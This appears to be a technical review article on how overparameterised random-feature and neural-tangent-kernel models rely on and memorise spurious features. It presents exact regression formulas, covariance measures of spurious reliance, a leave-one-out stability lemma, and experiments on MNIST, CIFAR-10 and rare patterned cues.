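# Spurious features and memorisation in overparameterised models: exact results for random-feature and neural-tangent-kernel learners

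## Random features and the neural tangent kernel: the two models that can be solved

A spurious feature is a part of a model's input that does not determine the correct answer, but trained models often rely on such features. Photographs of boats tend to have blue in the background, for example, so a model trained to tell boats from trucks may answer "boat" because of the blue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) illustrates the problem with two pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. If the truck from one picture replaces the boat in the other, any remaining tendency to answer "boat" must come from the background.

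Such a dependence can arise because the blue appears with boats throughout the training set. It can also arise when a single training photograph has an odd background unrelated to boats, and the model memorises that background together with the photograph's label. Researchers have found both effects in deep neural networks, with consequences for robustness, fairness and privacy.

Experiments of this kind show that the reliance exists, but they are less good at separating the effects of the data, the network's size and the training method, since changing one usually changes the others. A formula for the trained model would make it possible to separate them, but there is none for deep networks in general. Two simplified networks, the random-feature (RF) model and the neural-tangent-kernel (NTK) model, do have such a formula. Training either one amounts to linear regression on fixed features,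 so one can write down the final parameters and calculate the model's output for any doctored picture.

### Regression on a fixed feature map

Let z be an input made of D numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture. It consists of a core feature x, which determines the label g (the boat), and a spurious feature y (the background). A feature map φ turns z into a list of p numbers, and the model's output is a weighted sum of them:

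f(z) = φ(z)·θ

Training adjusts only the p parameters in θ. The map φ can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but the output is linear in θ, and everything below depends on this linearity. In binary classification, the labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of the output gives the predicted class.

Write Φ for the matrix whose n rows are the feature lists of the n training examples, and G for the list of their labels. Ridge regression chooses the θ that minimises

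(1/n)‖Φθ − G‖² + λ‖θ‖²

where λ is a penalty on large parameters. For λ > 0 the solution is unique:

θ̂(λ) = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI)⁻¹G

The matrix K = ΦΦᵀ in this formula is the kernel matrix. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product φ(zᵢ)·φ(zⱼ), which measures how similar the two are in feature space. Substituting the solution into the model gives f(z) = Σᵢ cᵢ φ(zᵢ)·φ(z), with c = (K + nλI)⁻¹G. The prediction for a new input is therefore a sum over the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to that input. A picture that shares only its background with a training example still has some similarity to it, which is how a spurious feature can affect the output.

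A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly. It is overparameterised when p exceeds n and it has enough parameters to interpolate. If K is invertible, infinitely many parameter vectors interpolate, and they form a space of p − n dimensions. They all fit the training data equally well, so the training method determines which one results.

Gradient descent on the squared error ends at the minimum-norm solution, the interpolating vector closest to the starting point θ₀:

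θ̂ = θ₀ + ΦᵀK⁻¹(G − Φθ₀)

Gradient descent reaches the interpolating vector closest to θ₀, for reasons Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) set out in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory. The gradient of the squared error is always a combination of the rows of Φ, which are the training examples' feature lists, so gradient descent never changes the part of θ at right angles to their span. Two interpolating vectors can differ only in that part. The one that gradient descent reaches has no displacement from θ₀ there, so by Pythagoras any other is further from θ₀. Ridge regression with λ shrinking to zero arrives at the same vector if θ₀ = 0, and stopping gradient descent early has roughly the effect of a positive λ.

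Suppose there is one training example, with a core feature of size 1, a spurious feature of size 2 and the label 5. Every θ with θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 fits it, including (5, 0), which puts no weight on the spurious feature. Gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction (1, 2), so it stops at θ = (1, 2). The spurious feature then contributes 4 to the output and the core feature contributes 1. The spurious feature gets the larger weight only because it is larger.

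### Interpolation and double descent

Statisticians long advised against models with enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. As the number of parameters p grows, test error first falls and then rises towards the interpolation threshold, which for these models is at p = n, where n is the number of training samples. Large neural networks are far past that threshold and still predict well, although they can fit labels that are pure noise. Their test error falls again as p increases past the threshold, a pattern called double descent.

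Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the whole test-error curve for the RF model with inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere. Near p = n the feature matrix is almost square, and random matrices of that shape tend to have singular values close to zero. Fitting the data exactly involves dividing by these values, so the parameters become enormous. In ordinary linear regression, the resulting peak in test error comes entirely from label noise. Mei and Montanari found that the RF model has a peak even without noise, because its systematic error also diverges at the threshold. Past the threshold, adding features can shorten the shortest interpolating parameter vector but never lengthen it, because the old solution still fits the data when the new parameters are set to zero.

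In their formulas, choosing the best penalty λ removes the peak, and the error falls steadily as p grows. When the signal is strong relative to the noise, the best λ is vanishingly small, so near-interpolation gives the lowest error, whereas a weak signal calls for a positive penalty. Near-interpolation can work best because the nonlinear part of the random features also acts as a ridge penalty.

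A model can fit noise exactly and still predict well. Bartlett and colleagues explain this by describing the interpolating solution as the sum of a simple component, which does the predicting, and a spiky component, which fits the rest of the training labels and is small on a typical fresh input. The spiky component should therefore add little to test error, but it may still matter for spurious features. An input that repeats the background of a training example is not a typical fresh input, so the spike from that example may not be small there.

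### The random-feature model

The RF model is a two-layer network whose first layer never learns. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed it in 2007 as a cheap stand-in for kernel methods. In the notation of Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, with σ for the activation function, the feature map is

φ(z) = σ(Vz)

Here V is a p × D matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance 1/D. Each row gives the weights of one neuron, which takes a random weighted sum of the input coordinates and applies σ to it. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

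The RF model keeps the nonlinearity of a real network, and its width can be varied independently of the input dimension. In plain linear regression the number of parameters equals the input dimension, so the effect of adding parameters cannot be separated from the effect of a larger input. Unlike in a real network, the labels have no influence on the RF model's features. Each neuron mixes boat pixels and background pixels at random, and training cannot change this mixture, only compensate for it through the output weights.

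### The neural tangent kernel model

The NTK model starts from a network in which the first layer does learn. Take k neurons, add up their outputs, and let training change the k × D matrix W of first-layer weights:

f(z; W) = Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·z)

This function is not linear in W. Near the initial weights W₀, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it, and the expansion is linear in the weights. The slope of the output with respect to wⱼ is σ′(wⱼ·z)z. Stacking these slopes for all neurons gives the feature map

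φ(z) = z ⊗ σ′(W₀z)

The symbol ⊗ means the list contains every product of an input coordinate with a neuron's derivative, so p = kD. For ReLU the derivative is 0 or 1, so the map is k copies of the input, each kept or set to zero by one neuron.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed why this expansion can stand in for the network. The kernel made from these slopes is random at the start of training and normally changes during it, but in the limit of infinite width it becomes a fixed function and stays constant. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that this turns a highly non-convex optimisation problem into a convex one and makes it possible to study the test error of a wide network through kernel regression.

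Width alone does not guarantee this. Bartlett and colleagues give a sufficient condition for two-layer networks whose output has an ordinary scale, which is that the number of parameters must exceed n². For 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with D = 3,072 and constants ignored, that means more than 30,000 neurons, whereas four neurons already bring the parameter count above n. A larger output scale, with an initial output of zero, lowers the requirement almost to n. With the smaller scale used in the mean-field limit, the weights move substantially however wide the network is, and the linear approximation fails.

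The NTK model thus includes the training of the inner weights and reflects the network's architecture through the slopes, but it holds those slopes fixed during training. Neither the NTK model nor the RF model can build features that concentrate on a few useful directions in the input, although a real network can. An exact theorem about NTK regression holds whether or not any real network stays close to that regression.

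### Hermite coefficients

The two models depend on their activation function through a short list of numbers. Hermite polynomials are polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated with one another when their argument G is a standard Gaussian variable. In the orthonormal version each also has mean square 1:

h₀(t) = 1,  h₁(t) = t,  h₂(t) = (t² − 1)/√2,  h₃(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6

An activation function is a sum of Hermite polynomials hₗ, σ = Σ μₗhₗ, where μₗ = E[σ(G)hₗ(G)] is its Hermite coefficient of degree l.

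The coefficients for ReLU can be computed by hand. The degree-one coefficient is μ₁ = E[G²·1{G > 0}] = 1/2. The degree-two coefficient is μ₂ = (E[G³·1{G > 0}] − E[G·1{G > 0}])/√2 = (2/√(2π) − 1/√(2π))/√2 = 1/(2√π). The squares of all the coefficients sum to E[σ(G)²] = 1/2, so the squares from degree one up sum to 1/2 − μ₀².

| Degree | Squared coefficient for ReLU | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/(2π) | 0.159 |
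| 1 | 1/4 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1/(4π) | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/(48π) | 0.007 |
| All from 1 up | 1/2 − 1/(2π) | 0.341 |

Some authors use polynomials without the square roots in the denominators, and their coefficients differ from these by known factors.

The squares matter because of an identity that Bombari and Mondelli's 2024 paper uses throughout. If two standard Gaussian variables u and v have correlation q, then

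E[σ(u)σ(v)] = Σₗ μₗ²qˡ

If every input has length √D, the weighted sums that a neuron with random weights computes for two inputs z and z′ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation q = z·z′/D. Averaged over many neurons, the similarity of the two inputs in the RF model is therefore Σ μₗ²qˡ, which depends on the inputs only through their overlap q. The NTK model has a similar formula, qΣ μ′ₗ²qˡ, where μ′ₗ are the coefficients of the derivative σ′ and the extra factor q comes from the copy of the input in the feature map.

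Two unrelated inputs with independent, centred coordinates have an overlap q of about 1/√D, which is 0.018 for D = 3,072. For ReLU, the degree-one term of this sum is then about 0.0045, and the degree-two term is about 170 times smaller. When an input is compared with itself, q = 1 and every term contributes its full coefficient. The higher degrees therefore hardly affect the similarity between unrelated examples, but they add to each example's similarity to itself.

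Inputs that share a background fall in between. Let α be the share of the input dimensions that is spurious. Two inputs with the same y and independent core features have an overlap of about α. With α = 1/2, the ReLU terms from degree one up add to 0.145, compared with 0.341 for an input with itself, a ratio of 43 per cent. These sums exclude the degree-zero term because it is the same for every pair. The ratio depends on the activation, and would be 50 per cent for a purely linear one and about 6 per cent for one made only of the degree-four polynomial.

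### What "exact" means

A trained model depends on the random draw of training examples and, for the RF model, on the random entries of V. Its test error and its reliance on a spurious feature are therefore random too. An exact result gives a formula for the fixed number that such a quantity approaches as n, D and p grow together, much as the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses approaches one half. Unlike the usual upper bounds in learning theory, the formula contains no unspecified constants.

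Mei and Montanari prove this kind of convergence for the test error of the RF model, with p/D and n/D held fixed, and their simulations lie close to the predicted curve. They let the sizes grow with λ positive and only then let λ go to zero. They only conjecture that the minimum-norm solution has the same limit.

Bombari and Mondelli's 2025 paper also gives a convergence rate for ridge regression. The probability that the covariance they use to measure reliance on y differs from its predicted value by t or more is at most C·d·exp(−dt⁴/C), where d = D/2 and C is an unspecified constant. The bound is weak unless d is large. At d = 1,000 and t = 0.25, it still exceeds 1 if C is 1 or more, so it guarantees nothing. For models of realistic size, simulations support the formula more than the theorem does.

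Exact results also need a rule for how fast the sizes grow relative to one another. Two regimes matter here:

- **n proportional to D.** The double-descent curve belongs to this regime, with p growing at the same rate. So does the ridge-regression result on correlated cues. Its extension to RF models lets p grow faster than n.
- **n much smaller than D².** The results on memorised backgrounds assume this. For the RF model, p must lie between n and D², up to logarithmic factors. For the NTK model, n must exceed D, k may grow no faster than D, and kD must exceed n by a logarithmic factor.

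Common image collections nominally satisfy the condition n ≪ D². MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each, and 784² is about 615,000. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and its D² is more than nine million.

The same condition limits what the models can learn. Bartlett and colleagues report that an RF model with many more parameters than examples recovers only the linear part of the target function when n is far above D but far below D². A general quadratic function of D inputs has about D²/2 coefficients, and the model needs a comparable number of examples to fit one. That calculation assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions, which photographs do not, because neighbouring pixels are alike. If the data fill only a subspace, its smaller dimension replaces D. The number of pixels is therefore not a reliable way to tell which regime a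 real data set is in.

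## What counts as a spurious feature, and what counts as memorising it

The blue background in most pictures of boats and the odd background of a single photograph are both spurious features, but they relate differently to the label across the population of pictures, so they need different measurements.

### Irrelevant features and correlated cues

An irrelevant feature is statistically independent of the label. In their 2024 experiments, Bombari and Mondelli make one by surrounding each picture with a border of random noise, 10 pixels wide for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST border turns a 28 × 28 digit into a 48 × 48 picture, about two thirds of which is noise (α ≈ 0.66). The border of a new picture gives no information about its label, so a model can link a border to a label only by memorising the training example in which they occurred together.

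A correlated cue predicts the label in the training distribution only because it correlates with the core feature. In their 2025 paper, Bombari and Mondelli use a coloured version of MNIST in which a zero is blue, and a one is red, with probability (1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.9, the colour matches the digit 95 per cent of the time. A model can learn this correlation from the training set as a whole, and the correlation also holds for new images from the same distribution.

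The 2024 paper assumes that x and y are independent. The 2025 paper lets them depend on each other, but y must be independent of the label once x is known. For example, if the shape of a digit is known, its colour gives no further information about the label. Real backgrounds usually contain both kinds of feature. The blue of the sea correlates with boats, while the exact pattern of waves in one photograph does not.

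### Two covariances

Both papers measure reliance on y by replacing the core feature with an independent one, x̃, like the truck that took the boat's place. They differ in where y comes from:

M = Cov( f([x̃, yᵢ]), gᵢ ), where yᵢ and gᵢ belong to a training example

C = Cov( f([x̃, y]), g ), where y and g belong to a fresh example from the population

C is the spurious covariance, and M is its counterpart for memorisation. If the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, C is half the difference between the model's average output on backgrounds from boat pictures and its average output on backgrounds from truck pictures.

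Only M can show that a model has memorised an irrelevant feature. A fresh example played no part in training, so its label is independent of the trained parameters. If its background is also independent of its label, then so is the model's output on that background, and C is exactly zero however much the model has memorised. A training label helped to determine the parameters, so the output on yᵢ can depend on gᵢ even though yᵢ contains no information about gᵢ.

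Linear regression on a single training example shows the difference. Suppose the labels are ±1 with equal probability, and the core feature x and background y have mean zero and squared lengths (1 − α)D and αD. Gradient descent from zero gives θ = g₁z₁/D. If the test input combines the training background with a new core feature x̃, the output is g₁(α + x̃·x₁/D). The term containing x̃ averages to zero, so M = α, or 0.66 for the MNIST border. If the background is also new, the output is g₁(x̃·x₁ + y·y₁)/D. This depends on the training label but not the new label, so C = 0.

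M measures memorisation alone only when the feature is irrelevant. A model that has learned from a million pictures that blue means boat will have a positive M on blue training pictures without memorising any of them. It will also have a positive C, so for a correlated feature, M minus C is a better sign of memorisation.

For real images, Bombari and Mondelli set the core pixels to zero instead of replacing them with another object. This is convenient, but the resulting image, a blank framed by noise, is unlike anything in the training set, so the model's output may partly reflect how it handles blanks.

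### Spurious accuracy and worst-group error

For classifiers, it is easier to measure spurious accuracy, the share of training examples whose label the model still returns when only the spurious part of the input remains. Chance level is 50 per cent for two balanced classes and 10 per cent for ten. With irrelevant features, a spurious accuracy clearly above chance indicates memorisation. A chance-level result does not rule it out, because the blank centre may push every output so far towards one class that the memorised borders shift the outputs without changing any predicted class.

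Worst-group error is a suitable measure when a spurious feature is correlated with the label. It is the highest error rate in any group after test pictures are grouped by label and spurious attribute. Suppose 950 of 1,000 boats have a blue background, and so do 50 of 1,000 trucks. A model that labels every picture with a blue background "boat" and every other picture "truck" gets 100 of the 2,000 pictures wrong, an average error of 5 per cent. But it mislabels every truck on a blue background, so its worst-group error is 100 per cent. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses this measure and proves that an overparameterised classifier can do worse on it than random guessing.

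The measure requires an attribute with few values and someone to annotate it. It can't be applied to noise borders, because each picture has its own border, so there are no groups to compare.

### Three senses of memorisation

Researchers variously use "memorisation" to mean fitting the training labels, depending on an individual example, or storing the inputs themselves. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), for instance, lists label, counterfactual and exact memorisation, and classes the leave-one-out notion described below as label memorisation.

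Interpolation means fitting the training labels. By itself, it is little evidence that the model memorised any one example, because the model might have answered correctly without having seen it. Random labels are an exception, since no pattern predicts them. Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that standard methods reach over 90 per cent training accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, even when all its labels are random.

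To separate memorised labels from predictable ones, Feldman compares training with and without the example:

mem(i) = Pr[ f(zᵢ) = gᵢ, trained on all n examples ] − Pr[ f(zᵢ) = gᵢ, trained without example i ]

Here f(zᵢ) is the predicted class, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if the difference exceeds a constant such as 0.5. *SoK* (2023), a review of the field, adopts the same idea under the name self-influence. Averaged over examples and data sets, the first probability is the training accuracy and the second is the test accuracy, so the average score equals the expected gap between the two. A model with 100 per cent training accuracy and 80 per cent test accuracy has an average score of about 0.2.

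Feldman used this definition to argue that accurate learning can require memorisation. Many classes contain rare subtypes that occur only once in the training set. One sample is not enough to determine whether its subtype will make up a useful share of future data, around 1/n, or almost none, so the safest course is to fit them all. In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 samples from 50,000 subtypes, and the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the samples are then the only ones of their subtype, and an algorithm that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such settings resemble typical data sets.

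Feldman's argument justifies memorising the label of a rare boat but not memorising the boat's background. The minimum-norm solution does not separate the two, because it fits an example using all of its features at once.

Feldman's score also differs from M in that it concerns the model's answer on the training example itself, whereas M concerns another input with the same background. If the model would classify a clearly written digit correctly without training on it, the digit's score is zero. Adding the digit to the training set may still raise the model's output on it from 0.7 to 1, and part of that rise can carry over to other inputs with the same border.

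Storing the inputs is a much stronger condition than fitting the labels, because the parameters must determine every pixel of the training images. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) find in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* that an RF model with p parameters fits n labels once p reaches n, but determines the training inputs only when p far exceeds Dn, where D is the input dimension. Intuitively, fitting the labels means satisfying n equations, whereas recovering the inputs means finding Dn unknown numbers.

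They illustrated this with 50 frogs and 50 trucks from CIFAR-10, so n = 100, D = 3,072 and Dn = 307,200. As they increased p, the training error went to zero after p = 100, but the error in recovering the pictures dropped only when p was of the order of 307,200. With ten times that many parameters, about three million, all 100 recovered pictures closely resembled the originals. They observed a similar threshold in small trained networks, counting only the last layer's parameters.

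The proof covers less than the experiments do:

- It shows that every recovered input lies close to some training input, but it rules out duplicates only for n = 2. For larger n, several recovered inputs could in principle be copies of the same picture.
- It assumes knowledge of the whole subspace that the training examples span in feature space. The trained parameters are only a single vector in that subspace.
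- It requires n to grow no faster than D, and it restricts the Hermite coefficients of the activation. ReLU violates the restriction, and in some runs with ReLU the recovered pictures were photographic negatives of the originals.
- It gives a sufficient number of parameters. Iurada and colleagues only suspect that recovering the whole data set is impossible when p is far below Dn, and even then a model might store a few unusual examples.

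A model can memorise a background without storing any picture. The 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 contain about 154 million values (Dn), but the theorem on memorised backgrounds in RF models applies only up to roughly D², or 9.4 million, parameters.

### A cue seen in a handful of examples

One face classifier, whose training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, rated every face on a pink background as more likely to be Tony Blair. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) cite this case from earlier work in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* and test how few examples are enough to cause such an effect.

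They used MNIST, a clothing data set of the same size called Fashion, and CIFAR-10. In each, they chose a target class and added a fixed pattern to between 0 and 5,000 of its training images (at most 1,000 for CIFAR-10). The seven patterns included small marks, noise of three strengths across the whole image, and a shape resembling the digit one. After training, they added the pattern to test images and computed a spurious score, the share of test images for which the predicted probability of the target class rose by more than 0.1. They repeated each measurement on five networks.

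With the strongest noise, three examples among 50,000 or more raised the score significantly on all three data sets, for both target classes tested. In some cases a single example was enough. Large patterns had much stronger effects than small ones. Across the seven patterns, the correlation between average size and average score was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the data set. Architecture also mattered, since with few examples, fully connected networks learned a small mark that the deep convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did not.

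Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed (for MNIST it stayed between 97.6 and 98.3 per cent across all models), so standard testing would not have revealed the problem. The strongest noise lowered accuracy even in networks trained without it, but accuracy on patterned images from other classes fell further when the training set included about 10 to 100 patterned examples.

Yang and colleagues also tested natural backgrounds with NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by object and by context, such as autumn or water. They removed one context from the training set and put back a few pictures of a single class in that context. In five of nine trials, adding ten such pictures made the network misclassify significantly more pictures of other objects in that context as that class.

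Whether these patterns are irrelevant features or correlated cues depends on the population. When three of MNIST's 60,000 images have the pattern and all three are zeros, the pattern's correlation with being a zero is only about 0.02, yet every image with the pattern is a zero. If future images with the pattern are equally likely to show any digit, the feature is irrelevant and the network has memorised a coincidence. If the pattern will keep appearing only on zeros, it is a correlated cue. A single example is equally consistent with both possibilities, so no training method could determine from the data which is correct.

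Yang and colleagues adopt the second account in their theory. They analyse the linear model with the lowest expected loss on a population in which a small share of one class has the pattern, so memorising individual examples plays no part. In their formula, the change in output grows smoothly from zero as the share increases, at first roughly in proportion to it, although they describe the result as a phase transition at a share of zero. The growth is very steep if the pattern is large compared with the ordinary variation in those pixels.

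C is a poor measure of such a cue. For example, in a task with two balanced classes, the pattern might appear on one in 10,000 boats and no trucks. If a model labels every image with the pattern a boat and is otherwise always right, C is only 0.00005, because almost no background drawn from the population contains the pattern. The spurious score avoids this problem by putting the pattern on every test image.

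Rare cues also show why the leave-one-out comparison requires training from scratch. Yang and colleagues continued training their networks for 70 epochs without the patterned images, and the spurious scores stayed about the same. An interpolating RF or NTK model already fits the remaining examples exactly, so the gradient is zero and continued training would leave the parameters unchanged.

### A cue that matters in some deployments

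Whether a feature is spurious depends on the labelling rule as well as on the picture. Suppose a harbour authority uses the boat classifier to count boats afloat, so that a boat on a trailer no longer counts. Water now helps determine the label, so it belongs in x. If we still treated water as y, even a perfect model would have a positive C, and removing its reliance on water would make the model worse.

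The label can also stay the same while the core feature becomes harder to see. In fog, the visible outline may leave doubt about whether an object is a boat, and the water around it helps to resolve that doubt. Water does not make the object a boat, so it remains spurious in the causal sense that Yang and colleagues use. But it adds information beyond what the object's visible pixels provide, so it fails the condition in Bombari and Mondelli's 2025 paper that y is uninformative once x is known. A positive C shows that a model uses the background in a way that tracks the label, but whether that is a fault depends on where people will use the model.

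### Zero covariance with a strong dependence

If a model ignores y, C is zero. The converse does not hold. Let x be +1 for a boat and −1 for a truck, let y be +1 for a blue background and −1 for any other, and consider the model f = x + 1 − xy:

| Picture | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Boat on blue | 1 | boat |
| Boat elsewhere | 3 | boat |
| Truck on blue | 1 | boat (wrong) |
| Truck elsewhere | −1 | truck |

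With boats and trucks equally common and inserted at random, the average output is 1 on both blue and other backgrounds, so C = 0. Yet the model misclassifies every truck on a blue background. At ρ = 0.9, its average error is 2.5 per cent and its worst-group error is 100 per cent.

In this example, the large output for boats elsewhere hides the dependence, and computing C from the predicted classes instead of the raw outputs would give 0.45. However, using the predicted classes does not always reveal the dependence. Suppose x and y are correlated Gaussian variables with mean zero, the label is x, and the model is f = x + y² − 1. Then C is zero for both the raw outputs and their signs, because y and −y have the same effect. For Gaussian data, C captures only the linear part of the dependence on y. Even a linear model can have C = 0 with large weights on the background if the combination of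 background pixels it uses is uncorrelated with the label.

The nonlinear gap matters less for the RF models in the 2025 paper than for networks that learn their own features, because the RF models' predictions are close to those of a linear model. A measure without this gap is the mean squared change in the model's output after swapping the background and keeping the core feature the same. It is zero only if the model ignores y on essentially all such inputs, but unlike C, it does not show whether the model's dependence on y follows the label.

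## How one training example leaves its trace: stability and feature alignment

If a model has memorised the background of a training picture, training without that picture would have changed its output on other pictures with the same background. For models that are linear in their parameters, this change is a fixed multiple of the change at the training picture itself, as Bombari and Mondelli prove in Lemma 4.1 of their 2024 paper. The lemma first appeared in an earlier version, *Stability, Generalization and Privacy* (2023), which treats the problem as one of privacy, where an attacker who knows the background of a training picture queries the model with it to recover the label.

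### The lemma

Let f be the model trained on all n examples and f₋₁ the model trained on all but the first, both from the same starting point θ₀. The stability with respect to example 1 is the difference between their outputs:

S₁(z) = f(z) − f₋₁(z)

Despite the name, a large value means that the model is sensitive to the example. Since f fits the label exactly, S₁(z₁) = g₁ − f₋₁(z₁). This is the leave-one-out residual, the error on example 1 of a model trained without it. According to the lemma, the change at any other input z is

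S₁(z) = F(z, z₁) · S₁(z₁), where F(z, z₁) = φ(z)·P⊥φ(z₁) / ‖P⊥φ(z₁)‖²

The projection P⊥ removes the part of a feature list that lies in the span of the other n − 1 training examples' feature lists. The factor F, called the feature alignment, equals 1 at z₁ and 0 at the other training examples, whose outputs cannot change because both models fit them. Elsewhere it can be negative or exceed 1. F depends on the inputs but not on the labels.

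The lemma holds for the minimum-norm solution when the kernel matrix K is invertible, for any data distribution and any fixed feature map φ.

### Deriving it

Let δ be the difference between the two parameter vectors, so that S₁(z) = φ(z)·δ.

1. Both models fit examples 2 to n exactly, so φ(zᵢ)·δ = 0 for each of them. In other words, δ is at right angles to their feature lists.
2. Gradient descent moves the parameters only along the training examples' feature lists, so δ is a combination of the n feature lists.
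3. Let u = P⊥φ(z₁) be the part of φ(z₁) that the other examples do not span. Every combination of the n feature lists that is at right angles to the last n − 1 is a multiple of u, so δ = cu for some number c.
4. It follows that S₁(z) = c φ(z)·u, and in particular S₁(z₁) = c‖u‖². Dividing the first equation by the second gives the lemma.

We can divide by ‖u‖² because it is at least the smallest eigenvalue of K, which is positive. Bombari and Mondelli's proof splits the projection onto all n feature lists into the projection onto the last n − 1 and the projection onto u, which is equivalent.

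If gradient descent starts from the parameters of f₋₁ and continues on all n examples, it also moves along u and stops at the same solution as training from scratch.

### A case by hand

Suppose an earlier example has features (1, 0, 0) and label 1, and a new example has features (1, 1, 1) and label 3. Gradient descent on the earlier example alone, starting from θ = 0, gives θ = (1, 0, 0). This predicts 1 for the new example, so the residual is 2.

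The earlier example spans the first coordinate, which leaves u = (0, 1, 1) with ‖u‖² = 2. For a query with features (1, 1, 0), φ(z)·u = 1, so the alignment is 1/2. The output at the query should therefore rise by half of 2, from 1 to 2. Training on both examples gives θ = (1, 1, 1), which fits both labels and outputs 2 at the query, as predicted.

Without the projection, the query's similarity to the new example would be 2/3. The alignment excludes the first coordinate because the earlier example has already fixed that coordinate's weight.

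### From the lemma to memorisation

Now let the query be [x̃, y₁], a new core feature with the background of example 1. Bombari and Mondelli prove for RF and NTK models that the alignment of this query with z₁ approaches a constant γ, which depends on the model and on α but not on the particular example or query. Replacing the alignment with γ gives

f([x̃, y₁]) = f₋₁([x̃, y₁]) + γ(g₁ − f₋₁(z₁))

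If the background is irrelevant, the first term on the right is independent of g₁, because f₋₁ comes from the other examples, x̃ is new and y₁ is independent of the label. Only the second term contributes to M, the covariance between the output and the training label:

M = γ · Cov(g₁, g₁ − f₋₁(z₁))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the residual is at most the root of its mean square. Since example 1 is a fresh example for f₋₁, this mean square is the test error R₋₁ of f₋₁. Therefore

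M ≤ γ · √R₋₁ · sd(g)

The formula for M is exact if the alignment is constant, the examples are independent, and the background is independent of both the core feature and the label. In a finite RF or NTK model, the alignment varies slightly, so the formula is approximate. The bound requires the same conditions and a nonnegative γ. It is tight only if the residual is a positive multiple of the label's deviation from its mean.

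For example, let the labels g have mean 0 and variance 1, and let γ = 0.25. If the leave-one-out prediction is 0.8g, the residual is 0.2g and M = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the prediction is only 0.5g, M = 0.125. The bound equals M in both cases. The 2023 version omits the square roots that appear in the later version. It gives the bound as γ·R₋₁·Var(g), which would be 0.01 in the first case, below the true value of 0.05.

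The bound also limits the attacker. Call the mean squared difference between f([x̃, y₁]) and g₁ the spurious loss. Expanding the square shows that it is at least Var(f) + Var(g) − 2M, and Cauchy–Schwarz shows that Var(f) is at least M²/Var(g). Together with the bound on M, this gives

spurious loss ≥ (sd(g) − γ√R₋₁)², as long as γ√R₋₁ ≤ sd(g)

In the two examples the right-hand side is 0.90 and 0.77, whereas always answering with the average label has a loss of 1. This protection is weaker than it looks, because an output of exactly 0.05g has a loss of 0.90 but its sign reveals every binary label. In practice, variation in f₋₁([x̃, y₁]) hides the label, and an attacker can remove much of it by using the same blank core for every query.

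### Does better generalisation mean less memorisation?

Bombari and Mondelli conclude that memorisation weakens as generalisation improves. In one experiment they trained an RF model with 100,000 neurons on Gaussian data with D = 1,000. As they increased n, test accuracy rose and spurious accuracy fell. They found the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in neural networks that learn their own features.

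Linear regression shows why the two often move together. Suppose the D input coordinates are independent with equal variance, the labels are a noise-free linear function of the input with variance 1, and n is below D. On average, the other n − 1 examples determine a share (n − 1)/D of the signal. The remaining share, 1 − (n − 1)/D, equals both the test error and the covariance between label and residual. M is therefore γR₋₁, with γ = α for linear features. With a single training example (n = 1), M = α. When the test error is 0.25, M is 0.25γ, half the upper bound.

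The bound alone does not establish the claim, because a ceiling on M can fall without M falling. The identity shows what M depends on. If b is the slope when one regresses the leave-one-out prediction on the label, then M = γ(1 − b)Var(g). M therefore depends on how far the predictions fall short of the labels in proportion. Other errors raise R₋₁ without raising M. With unit-variance labels, γ = 0.25 and an error e that is uncorrelated with the label and has variance 1:

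| Leave-one-out prediction | Test error | M | Upper bound on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8g | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5g | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1.2g | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| g + e | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last model has by far the largest test error, but its output on a training background has zero covariance with the label. The third model overshoots, so a training background pushes its output away from the label.

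The claim also assumes that γ stays the same. This is reasonable when an NTK model is trained on more data, since its limiting γ depends only on α and the activation function. In an RF model, γ also depends on the other training examples, through the projection. Switching to a different model can change γ a lot. A model that predicts 0.9g with γ = 0.6 has a test error of only 0.01, but its M is 0.06, higher than that of the first model in the table.

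### Label noise and benign overfitting

The 2023 version assumes that the core feature determines the label exactly. Real labels contain mistakes. Let g = s + ε, where s is the part that depends on the core feature and ε is noise with mean 0 and variance τ², independent of the input. The leave-one-out prediction cannot depend on the noise in the label of the example left out, so

M = γ · Cov(s, s − f₋₁(z₁)) + γτ²

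More data can shrink the first term to zero, but not the second. Even if f₋₁ recovers s perfectly, training on example 1 forces the model to fit ε₁, which adds a share γ of ε₁ to its prediction on any input with the same background. If 5 per cent of balanced ±1 labels are flipped, the noise variance is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. With the best possible leave-one-out prediction and γ = 0.25, M is still about 0.048.

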